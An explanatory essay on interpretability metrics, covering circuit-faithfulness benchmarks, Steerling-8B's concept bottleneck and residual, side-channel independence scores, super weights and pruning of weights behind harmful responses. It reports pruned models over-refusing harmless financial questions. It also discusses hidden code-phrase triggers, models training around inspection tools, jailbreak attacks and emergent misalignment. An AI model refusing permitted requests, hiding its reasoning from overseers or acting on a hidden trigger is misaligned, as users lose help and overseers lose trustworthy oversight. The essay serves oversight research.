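A circuit's faithfulness usually rises as researchers add components, so a score at one size is a poor measure of the method that found the circuit. Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare methods across sizes. Its circuit track uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and tests them on naming the indirect object, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions. Each method ranks a model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% in turn, replaces everything else with its value on a matched input, and measures faithfulness at each size.

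Two scores summarize the resulting curve. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under it, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. They differ because faithfulness, like loss recovered, can exceed 1. If faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, the CPR is 1.0, the same as for a perfect match at every size. The CMD is 0.5, because faithfulness is 0.5 away from 1 at every size. Anyone claiming to have explained what a model does should report CMD, since a circuit that favors the right answer more strongly than the model does also misdescribes the model.

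*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the following CMD scores on MIB's private test data. EAP-IG-inputs, the strongest method overall in the original benchmark, uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection.

| Task and model | Random circuits | EAP-IG-inputs | Best method listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
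| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Both scores give each percentage point of circuit size the same weight, so circuits containing more than half of the model determine half of the result. The simple tasks look nearly solved, but a CMD of 0.03 is possible even if faithfulness is zero for every circuit small enough for a person to study, which means circuits with up to about 3% of the model's connections.

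The 2025 entrants improved on the original methods mainly by averaging several rankings and dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) reported that, compared with the original methods, its method, RelP, had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two.

As of September 2026, the top entry on the official leaderboard was the method from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). It learns a ranking of components by repeatedly keeping a random number of the top ones, ablating the rest and adjusting the ranking to preserve the right answer. Its average CPR was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, which is a large lead in finding components that favor the right answer. But a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' margins average 5.6 times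 the model's own, so their CMD must be at least 5.6 − 1 = 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

Arora and colleagues point out the overshooting and the excessive weight on large circuits. They add a score that counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also favor small circuits, and they cap faithfulness at 1. In one of their comparisons, the first set of circuits recovered the behavior from the smallest sizes onward, while the second recovered none of it until the circuits reached about 1% of the model, and then overshot. The second set scored higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94), but the first scored higher on the new score (0.76 to 0.59).

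In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method with the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released, across 12 combinations of model and task. These circuits consist of whole components, unlike the connection-level circuits at the top of the leaderboard. The average CMD was about 0.24 for Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method and 0.92 for the released circuits. In a separate comparison on 15 combinations, each method tended to do best on the kind of test it was trained for. The method trained to keep the answer while ablating everything else scored best on faithfulness in eight combinations, and the method trained to destroy the answer by removing the circuit scored best on the kill score in 12.

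None of these scores shows whether a method finds the mechanism the model uses, because nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a small model to implement a known circuit and checked how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Exact removal of one connection at a time scored 0.28, even though it had one of the best CMD scores on GPT-2 small. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the failure. They also warn that removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing several at once.

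## How to measure what bypasses the interpretable part

Some models compute their output from concepts that people can name, plus a leftover that nobody can interpret. By Guide Labs' own measure, 87.6% of the output of its language model Steerling-8B comes from concepts. But the leftover can determine which word the model writes, and a concept can carry information that its name doesn't describe. Comparing competing outputs is more informative than this percentage, as is switching off the leftover and counting how many predictions change.

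### Concept bottlenecks, side channels and leakage

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two steps. One network scores an input, such as a photo of an animal, for concepts like "stripes" and "fur". A second network predicts the species from those scores alone. If the model has wrongly scored "stripes", a user can correct the score and get a new prediction.

The list of concepts is rarely complete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that must recognize reptiles but has no concept for scales. Many designs therefore add a side channel of unlabelled numbers, which usually makes the model more accurate.

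Information can also get past the bottleneck through the concept scores themselves, which is called leakage. Suppose a model scores "stripes" at 0.9 for tigers and 0.8 for zebras. Both scores mean "striped", so the concept would pass a check for accuracy, but the second network can use the exact number to tell tigers from zebras. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to soft labels like these. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 produces hard labels, which would remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.8.

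Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(concept score; answer) > I(true concept label; answer)

If half the animals are tigers and half are zebras, the true label "striped" is the same for all of them and gives 0 bits of information about the species. Scores of 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other give 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species. A concept's scores can leak information about another concept in the same way.

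*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test. Researchers sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, from weakest to strongest. They then train two linear classifiers to predict the answer from the first few concepts, one using the true labels and the other using the model's scores. If the second classifier does better, the scores contain information that the labels don't. The test needs true labels for every concept, and it can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

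Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. When the concept list is incomplete, leakage can restore accuracy, and users can still correct the concepts if developers train the model to predict well after such corrections. This is a good argument for tolerating leakage in, say, a tool that radiologists correct as they use it, but it doesn't support the claim that the named concepts account for a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that concern about models exploiting misleading correlations is legitimate, but sets the problem aside because it affects neural networks in general.

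### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Steerling-8B has both a bottleneck and a side channel. At each position in a text, its transformer produces an internal state h, which is a list of numbers. The concept module rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the known (labelled) concepts, u is the corresponding sum for the discovered concepts, and the residual ε is what remains of h after subtracting k and u. The equation therefore holds by definition, even if the concepts are useless.

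The model's last step is linear. The logit of a token y is the dot product of h with a vector W_y for that token. The logit therefore splits exactly into the same three parts:

logit of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

Guide Labs summarizes the split with a measure called Concept Contribution:

Concept Contribution = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The company measures the share of a logit that comes from known and discovered concepts rather than the residual. If the known concepts contribute 6, the discovered concepts 3 and the residual 1, that share is 90%. The company averages it over predictions on held-out text.

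The "over 84%" figure comes from the release announcement in February 2026. The technical report gives 85.1% at the end of the main training run and 87.6% after mid-training, a shorter run on 150 billion tokens. During mid-training, Guide Labs raised the residual's dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.3. Dropout randomly switches off part of a network during training, which here discourages the model from relying on the residual. The company also limited each prediction to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts.

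The earlier design that Ismail and colleagues described had no residual, which makes Concept Contribution 100% by construction. Guide Labs later compared designs with and without a residual in models with roughly a billion parameters. Without one, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%. The company kept the residual. Removing it from the finished Steerling-8B did little damage on several benchmarks, but that model had been able to use the residual throughout its training.

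### A smaller share of parameters and a larger share of output

Guide Labs uses the same concept library for models of every size, so the concept module grows in proportion to the model's width (the length of h), while the transformer grows with the square of the width and with the number of layers. The module's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to about 4% in Steerling-8B, and Guide Labs expects it to be less than 1% in the largest models.

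Guide Labs reports that Concept Contribution rises with training compute over the same range. If we count the module as the explained part, its share of the parameters falls by a factor of about 22 while its share of the behavior increases. These trends are compatible because Concept Contribution measures only the last step, and in a larger model, far more of the computation happens in the transformer before that step.

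The rising trend is noisy. Compute accounted for 52% of the variation in Concept Contribution among the small models of Steerling's type, and 63% among ordinary next-token models. The trend predicted 91.9% for Steerling-8B, and the measured value was 87.6%. Guide Labs describes this as close, and the difference is only 4.3 percentage points, but the residual's share was about 50% larger than predicted (12.4% instead of 8.1%).

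Design choices also affect the score. In another test on models with about a billion parameters, Guide Labs compressed the matrix that stores the discovered concepts. Concept Contribution fell from about 90% to 80%, doubling the residual's share, but the model's measured capabilities didn't change. So a difference of a few points between two designs is weak evidence that people understand one of them better.

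### What the score counts as explained

Concept Contribution does not measure how the transformer selects which concepts to activate. Suppose the transformer had learned the rule from the invented request filter, and responded to a code phrase by activating the concepts "politeness" and "agreement". The model would comply, and Concept Contribution could be 100%. The explanation would correctly list those concepts as the source of the output, but it would not show that the code phrase had activated them.

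Guide Labs defines inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular kinds of attribution, "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head", and says it does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

The score also counts discovered concepts as explained, and these make up three quarters of the dictionary. Guide Labs trains them to reproduce whatever the correct known concepts leave over, and calls them "learned residual features" in *Steerling*, the model's code repository. People can interpret some of them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports one for British spelling and another for "you" in six languages. But the labels for these concepts need the same checks as labels for a sparse autoencoder's features. Until someone checks them, a discovered concept is closer to the residual than to a known concept.

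A stricter score would count only the known concepts as explained. In the example with contributions of 6, 3 and 1, it would be 60% instead of 90%. Anyone can calculate this score for Steerling-8B, because the repository includes code that splits each token's logit into the three parts. At the other extreme, a caption in Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) lists the residual as one of "three interpretable components". Counting all three as explained would always give a score of 100%.

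Even the known concepts may leak, meaning that they encode information their labels don't describe. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculation would measure the concept's effect correctly, but "sports" would describe it incompletely. To limit leakage, the company often replaced the model's own concept strengths with the correct ones during training, which left less room for extra information in them. In tests on smaller models, this helped keep concepts close to their labels. An AI judge rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's most strongly promoted words matched its label. The average reached about 3.7 when half of the strengths were still replaced late in training, but stalled near 2.6 when the replacement stopped completely.

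Correct labels aren't available when people use the model, so Guide Labs phased out the replacement during mid-training. The average rating did not fall and ended at 3.77. But the strengths are soft labels, and by the end of training nothing prevented the model from using their exact values to improve its predictions. Even if only the first decimal of each of the 32 active strengths mattered, they could take 10³² combinations, far more than the 100,281 tokens in the vocabulary. This doesn't show that Steerling-8B leaks, but its good performance at detecting known concepts doesn't rule out leakage, because a perfectly accurate concept can still leak, as the tiger and zebra scores did.

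In a forum post about Guide Labs' release, a critic objects that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The critic compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of the tool people use to inspect it. A model trained this way could learn to produce the readings its trainers want while doing its real reasoning where the tool doesn't detect it.

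The objection is wrong about the last step. Each logit is a sum that includes the concepts as terms, so changing a concept's strength changes the logit by exactly the calculated amount. The objection is more convincing about the earlier computation, which the exact sum did not guarantee control over. Guide Labs tested whether adding a concept's vector to the transformer's layers would make the model write about that concept. At the end of the main training run, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text, adding the vector scored 1.02, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. After Guide Labs trained the model to respond to added vectors, their score rose to 1.15.

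### Scoring the choice between tokens

The most serious problem with Concept Contribution appears even if every concept is perfectly understood. Suppose two tokens compete to be the next word:

| Token | From concepts | From residual | Logit | Concept Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +1 | 10 | 90% |
| B | 9 | −1 | 8 | 90% |

The concepts contribute equally to tokens A and B, so without the residual, each would get half of the probability they share. With the residual, A gets 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, of it, and a model that always picks the most likely token outputs A every time. Both tokens have a Concept Contribution of 90%, even though the residual alone determines which one is chosen. If A begins a refusal and B begins a harmful answer, the concepts account for none of the model's choice between them.

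The score doesn't reflect this because it is calculated from one logit at a time, while a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the concepts added another 90 to every token's logit, Concept Contribution would rise to 99% for both A and B, but no probability would change.

Taking absolute values can also understate the residual's role. Suppose the known concepts contribute +10 to a logit, the discovered concepts −9 and the residual +2. The logit is 3, and Concept Contribution is 19/21, or about 90%. But the known and discovered concepts together add only +1, so the residual supplies two thirds of the logit.

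A better score would measure the difference between competing outputs, as ablation tests do when they compare "Mary" with "John". A's lead over B is the sum of two margins:

concept margin = (k + u)·(W_A − W_B)

residual margin = ε·(W_A − W_B)

In the table, the concept margin is 0 and the residual margin is 2. If the concept margin were 5 and the residual margin −2, A would still lead by 3, so the residual would weaken the preference for A without reversing it. If the margins were −0.5 and 2, the concepts would favor B but the model would choose A. A developer could report how often the residual reverses the choice or breaks a tie, along with the typical size of both margins. A stricter version would count only named concepts, using k alone for the concept margin and moving the contribution of u to the other margin.

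The choice of competitors depends on the claim. For ordinary text, the developer can check whether the top token stays the same without the residual, which takes every token into account, including one that previously ranked third. For a claim about refusals, the natural competitors are tokens that begin a refusal and tokens that begin compliance.

Comparing single-token predictions may not be enough for Steerling-8B, because it fills in each block of 64 tokens starting with the positions it is most confident about, not strictly from left to right. The residual affects that confidence, so it can change the order in which the model fills positions, and so the words it chooses later. An auditor should also generate complete answers with and without the residual and compare the model's behavior in them.

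### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a score based on whole predictions. They run a model in two modes. In the default mode, the side channel works normally. In the bottleneck mode, it has the same setting for every input, so only the concepts can carry information about the particular input. The Sidechannel Independence Score is

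SIS = inputs with the same prediction in both modes / all inputs

If a model classifies 1,000 photos and its prediction changes on 60 of them when the side channel is turned off, its SIS is 94%. The score doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct.

This makes the SIS more sensitive than comparing benchmark results, which is how Guide Labs tested the removal of its residual. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and removing its side channel makes 50 of those answers wrong and 50 others right. Accuracy stays at 70%, so the side channel appears to do nothing. But at least 100 answers have changed, so the SIS is at most 90%.

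SIS also differs from an older measure, the completeness score, which estimates how much of the information needed for the task the concepts contain. Suppose the concepts contain all of it, but the model computes its answer only from a side channel that encodes the same information in an unreadable form. The completeness score would be perfect, but SIS would usually be low because the predictions would no longer depend on the input once the side channel was off.

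Debot and Marra count a channel as interpretable only if its developers trained it to match concepts that people understand. By that standard, Steerling-8B's discovered concepts belong to the side channel, and a strict test would switch them off along with the residual.

Debot and Marra round each concept score to a hard label of 0 or 1 before the final prediction and prevent the task's training signal from altering the concepts. Without these protections, a model could raise its SIS by moving information from the side channel into the exact values of its concept scores. Steerling-8B has neither protection at the end of its training, so a high SIS would be weaker evidence that its predictions rest on the named concepts.

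### What happened when researchers penalized the side channel

Debot and Marra tested five model designs on two image datasets. CelebA has about 200,000 photos of celebrities, and the models had to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive from concepts such as "blond hair" and "beard", which don't contain all the information needed. In MNIST-Addition, the models had to add two handwritten digits. The concepts there identified the digits, so they were sufficient for the task.

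Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the addition task with designs that could have solved it from the concepts alone. A model can therefore rely on a side channel that developers added to supply missing information, even when the concepts would be enough.

The researchers then added a training penalty for differences between the predictions in the two modes. This raised SIS substantially, and they could adjust the size of the penalty to trade accuracy for independence from the side channel. Sometimes the loss of accuracy was small. For a model with a linear final step on CelebA, accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unlabelled numbers from the side channel, whereas with it the largest belonged to concepts such as "gray hair".

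Part of the improvement in SIS may come from how the researchers switched off the side channel. Models trained with the penalty learned the fixed setting used in their bottleneck mode, while many models trained without it were given the average of their side channel's values. As with mean ablation, using an average may change predictions for reasons unrelated to the lost information. A fairer comparison would also fit the best fixed setting for the unpenalized models.

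Debot and Marra also tried dropout, switching off the whole side channel for randomly chosen training batches. This raised SIS, but less than the direct penalty did. Guide Labs uses a form of dropout on its residual, so a penalty on changed predictions might further reduce Steerling-8B's reliance on the residual. But the evidence comes from small image classifiers and may not carry over to a language model.

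On the addition task, designs with a linear final step could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. A simpler example shows why. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can be right in every case, because if either concept alone pushes the sum above the threshold, both together push it higher still. But the side channel can compute "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and a weighted sum of those works. The model then depends on the side channel even though the concepts contain all the information it needs. So a low SIS can mean that the readable part of the model is too simple for the task, even when the list of concepts is complete.

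### The margin of error

Debot and Marra point out that a score measured on a sample can come with a statistical guarantee. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sample average can be far from the true average:

probability of an error of at least t ≤ 2 · e^(−2nt²)

where n is the number of independently drawn inputs. For a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 inputs, they give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That interval is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives

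t = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.69 / 2000) = 0.043

The correct interval from Hoeffding's inequality is therefore 60% plus or minus 4.3 percentage points, or 55.7% to 64.3%. At plus or minus 2 points, the inequality guarantees only about 10% confidence, and reaching 95% would take about 4,600 inputs. The inequality is cautious because it works for any true value, but even the usual normal approximation gives plus or minus 3 points. The mistake is in a worked example and doesn't affect the experiments, but anyone who used the 2-point margin in an audit would overstate the precision of the estimate.

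For scores near 100%, it is better to directly calculate an upper limit on how often the side channel changes predictions. Suppose no prediction changes in 1,000 tests. If the side channel changed 0.3% of predictions, the chance of seeing no changes would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the side channel could still change up to about 3 predictions in 1,000. This limit applies only to inputs like the ones tested, so it doesn't cover a code phrase that is absent from the test set.

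## How to find small components with large effects

A component can contain a tiny fraction of a model's parameters and still determine much of its behavior. In the language model Llama-7B, setting one weight out of about 7 billion to zero raises the loss by more than 5 nats and makes the model write gibberish. That weight is easy to find because it affects the model's output on every text. A component that affects only the responses to certain requests is much harder to find, and researchers usually need examples of the behavior it produces before they can look for it.

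### How a small part can dominate

Some small parts feed everything downstream. An early weight that writes a huge number into the residual stream affects all the later layers.

Other small parts act as gates that determine whether the work of larger parts reaches the output. Billions of a model's weights could contribute to an answer, but if a few others make the model refuse, the user never sees that answer.

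A part can also have a large effect on rare inputs and none on the rest. For example, the weight of −40 in the invented request filter acts only on the code phrase.

### One token in a million

Removing a component that rarely acts barely changes measures based on averages. Suppose removing one raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million and changes nothing elsewhere. The average loss rises by 5/1,000,000 = 0.000005 nats. In the four-layer model of Bushnaq and colleagues, uniform guessing is 8.12 nats worse than the original model, so an explanation that lacks only this component would still recover 99.99994% of the loss. The leftover term Delta accounts for a loss difference of about 0.01 nats in that model, which could be the combined effect of 2,000 such components.

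On the token itself, a loss increase of 5 nats divides the probability by e⁵, or about 148, so a probability of 90% becomes 0.6%. If the token begins a refusal, the model will almost always write something else. A service that generates a billion tokens daily would reach this situation about a thousand times a day.

A longer test can still miss the rare case. A million randomly chosen tokens have a 37% chance of not including it, and it takes 3 million to reduce that chance to 5%. Even if the test includes it, its effect may be hard to detect in the average, because replacing part of a model with an explanation also causes many small errors. If these vary by about 0.5 nats from token to token, the average over n tokens is uncertain by 0.5/√n. Reducing that uncertainty to half of the rare case's 0.000005-nat effect on the average would take (0.5/0.0000025)², or 40 billion, tokens.

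However, a single rise of 5 nats is ten times the typical error, so it would stand out in a list of the tokens whose loss changed most. Researchers looking for rare effects should read that list as well as the average. The list will also contain ordinary errors, since these are sometimes much larger than usual, but someone can check a few hundred tokens by hand.

### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe one weight in Llama-7B that they call a super weight. When they set it to zero, the model's perplexity on a standard text rose from 5.67 to 1,211 (a rise in loss from 1.7 to 7.1 nats per token), and its average accuracy on seven question sets fell from 70% to 35%. When they kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest others, some of which were larger than it, perplexity rose only to 6.08, a loss increase of 0.07 nats per token.

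The super weight is in the last matrix of an early MLP. Each output of this matrix is the sum of thousands of inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose one input is 300 and its weight is 2, while the other products mostly cancel and add up to 2. The output is 602, and 600 of that comes from one weight. A product this large creates a massive activation like those that distort explained variance, and its size in later layers is the same whatever the prompt.

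According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary of the research, the activation biases the model away from common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B predicted "cold" with 81% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the massive activation, the model recovered about two fifths of the lost accuracy, so the activation accounts for only part of the weight's effect.

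*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* describes how to find a super weight by running the model on a single prompt. The weight is in a layer where both the input and the output of the MLP's down-projection matrix contain a spike. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. To find any others, the weight is removed and the search repeated until the spikes are much smaller. Most of the models examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

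Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in ten models. They used the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published for five models and picked the largest weights in the other five. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
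|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Published coordinates | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | Published coordinates | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | Published coordinates | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Size | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Size | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 |

All five models with published coordinates collapsed when the weights at those coordinates were removed, and OLMo-1B's perplexity increased by a factor of 3,663. In the other five models, the weights were chosen by size, and removing them had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon doesn't apply to all language models, but their experiment can't show this. Yu and colleagues had already found that most very large weights are harmless, so a search by size could easily miss a super weight in those five models. The result is good evidence that size is a poor guide to which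 weights matter.

In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) gives better evidence that models differ. Wesel searched for activation spikes in several mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. All of the models had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when they were removed. Its three super weights are in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing one activation channel made LLaDA-8B repeat itself endlessly, while removing the largest channel in Llama-3.1-8B only slightly reduced its accuracy.

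Wesel also found that some spikes appeared on the original demonstration prompt but disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts. So one prompt is enough to produce candidates, but researchers should check them on others. Subramanian and colleagues did this for OLMo-1B and found nine positions that produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 passages they tried.

The choice of test matters even for damage this severe. Without its super weights, OLMo-7B could no longer predict ordinary text, but it still answered 60.5% of a set of four-choice science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. Picking the most likely of four given answers evidently requires much less of the model than writing one.

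### Why a super weight explains so little

Removing a super weight makes a model fail at almost every task, so an ablation test would attribute nearly everything the model does to that weight. For the same reason, knowing about the weight does little to explain how the model performs any particular task.

A weight with a large effect can also be replaceable. *Superweight Surgery* zeroed one weight in OLMo-1B, which raised the loss from 2.86 to 7.97 nats. It then trained an addition to a single row of the same matrix, which lowered the loss to 3.23 and so repaired about 93% of the damage. The addition changed many entries in the row rather than simply restoring the missing weight, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the repair much worse.

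Subramanian and colleagues tested whether important weights are also good ones to train. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of OLMo-1B's largest weights on science questions and froze the rest. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing, and training the neighboring weights as well didn't help. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix, accuracy rose to 64%. They ran this control only once, and most of the weights in the failed runs were large but not super weights, since a model has only a handful of those. But the difference is big enough to show that a weight's size or importance doesn't make it a good one to train.

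### Weights that harmful responses depend on

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked specifically for weights that matter for harmful responses but not for much else. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

They began with 412 harmful requests and harmful responses to them, and scored each weight w as

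score = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's loss on a response and ∂L/∂w is the gradient, or how fast that loss changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the score. For example, if w is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.02, the score is −0.01, so removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.01 nats. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps to produce the response. The advantage of this estimate is speed, because one calculation of the gradient scores every weight at once.

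The researchers then scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, to find the weights that matter for harmless tasks. They zeroed the weights that ranked near the top for harmful responses unless those weights also ranked near the top for ordinary ones. For Llama, the cutoffs were the top 0.004% of weights for harmful responses and the top 0.07% for ordinary ones. They removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

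To measure the effect, they used attacks that normally get these models to comply, and an automatic judge that rates responses from 0 for a refusal or harmless answer to 1 for full, specific compliance. On validation requests in the hardest condition, pruning could lower the rating by 82% in Llama and by 95% and 91% in the two Qwen models, while reducing accuracy on trivia questions by no more than five percentage points. On a separate set of requests, Llama's rating in that condition fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so much of the ability remained. Across five other types of attack, the reductions ranged from 32% to over 99%.

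This change barely affects average loss. Llama's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 6.8 to 7.1, an increase in loss of 0.04 nats. Measured against uniform guessing, the pruned model recovers more than 99% of the original's loss, although it behaves very differently on harmful requests.

The weights were partly shared between types of harm. When the researchers chose weights using only requests about malware, removing those weights also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. They excluded requests that belonged to both the category used to choose weights and the category being tested, so overlapping examples don't explain the transfer.

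Three controls make the result more convincing. Removing random weights, matched to the top-scoring ones in number per matrix and distribution of sizes, changed neither harmful responses nor general performance. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful responses less than removing the top ones did. The third control showed that the method doesn't isolate every ability. When the researchers applied it to factual knowledge, removing the weights that mattered for trivia answers also damaged harmful responses roughly in proportion.

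Safety training seems to make the weights separable. With the same limit on lost trivia accuracy, pruning could reduce harmful responses by 92% in the safety-trained Llama but by only 48% in the version before that training. Orgad and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through successive stages of training. In the hardest condition, pruning could reduce harmful responses by 38.5% after the model had learned from example answers and by 94% after it had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. They say a more controlled study is needed to establish which part of the training is responsible. A figure like 0.001% describes only one model at one stage of its training.

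### Side effects and recovery

Pruning also made the models more cautious about harmless requests. Llama's refusal rate on ordinary questions about financial advice rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered almost all of these questions, but often apologized first. General benchmarks had shown only modest losses, mostly in following instructions, so they would not have revealed Llama's refusals. Anyone who removes a small component should test the topics closest to the target as well as general ability.

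The added caution accounts for only part of the drop in harmful responses. In tests where the models could not refuse, the pruned versions often wrote repetitive or meaningless text instead of a usable answer. They could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on harmful examples, much of the ability to produce harmful responses returned, so pruning had left most of the underlying knowledge in place. The recovery was incomplete, since some responses had the form of a harmful answer but none of the details that would make it useful.

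Orgad and colleagues call the weights necessary but not sufficient for harmful responses. If all the other weights were set to zero, the model could not produce coherent text, because writing any response also requires grammar, knowledge and other abilities. It would therefore be wrong to say that 0.001% of the parameters contain a model's harmful behavior, or that explaining those weights is enough to explain that behavior.

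### Refusal as a gate

Orgad and colleagues found that refusal depends on weights in five to seven consecutive layers, or 11–16% of the model. The weights behind harmful responses were more spread out. In Llama, no range shorter than half the layers reproduced the full effect of pruning, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. On three sets of 30 harmful requests that only the safety-trained model had refused, copying the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals, while copying the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. When they copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, the most effective single block was always layers 8–11.

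The effects of the blocks were not additive. In five of six series of experiments, copying another block sometimes reduced the number of refusals. In one of the two model pairs, copying the MLP weights also led to over-refusal, and the model with all of them copied refused 11 of 30 harmless requests.

Estimates of the share of a model responsible for its safety behavior vary widely. Zong and colleagues cite earlier work that put it at around 3% of parameters, and *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) cites a study in which intervening on about 5% of neurons restored most safety behavior. These figures are thousands of times larger than the share that Orgad and colleagues pruned, but they come from different methods and refer to different behaviors.

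Finding one small set of weights that a behavior depends on doesn't rule out others. Orgad and colleagues compared two methods of finding weights that refusal depends on. In Llama, the two sets overlapped by just 0.02%, yet removing either one had similar effects on behavior. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal also involves several distinct directions in a model's activations, but that steering along any of them has much the same effect.

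### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment also depends on few weights, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

For each topic, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and recorded its answers to another 1,000 prompts. They used these answers to score the weights, pruned the original model, and fine-tuned the pruned version on the same 5,000 examples. The pruned model learned the narrow bad behavior as well as the unpruned one did, but gave fewer misaligned answers on other topics. In most cases, removing weights chosen using one topic also reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another. Removing random weights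 did not help, and removing the weights for harmful responses helped only occasionally, which suggests that harmful responses and this broader misalignment have largely separate causes.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for attention heads instead of single weights. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three topics. For each copy, they calculated the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned responses. They then inserted the output of one fine-tuned head at a time into the original model and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the activations in the direction of that difference.

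Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random and independent, the expected number of heads shared by all three would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. But the rankings weren't independent, because all three used the same original model and the same pairs of responses, which came from the medical copy.

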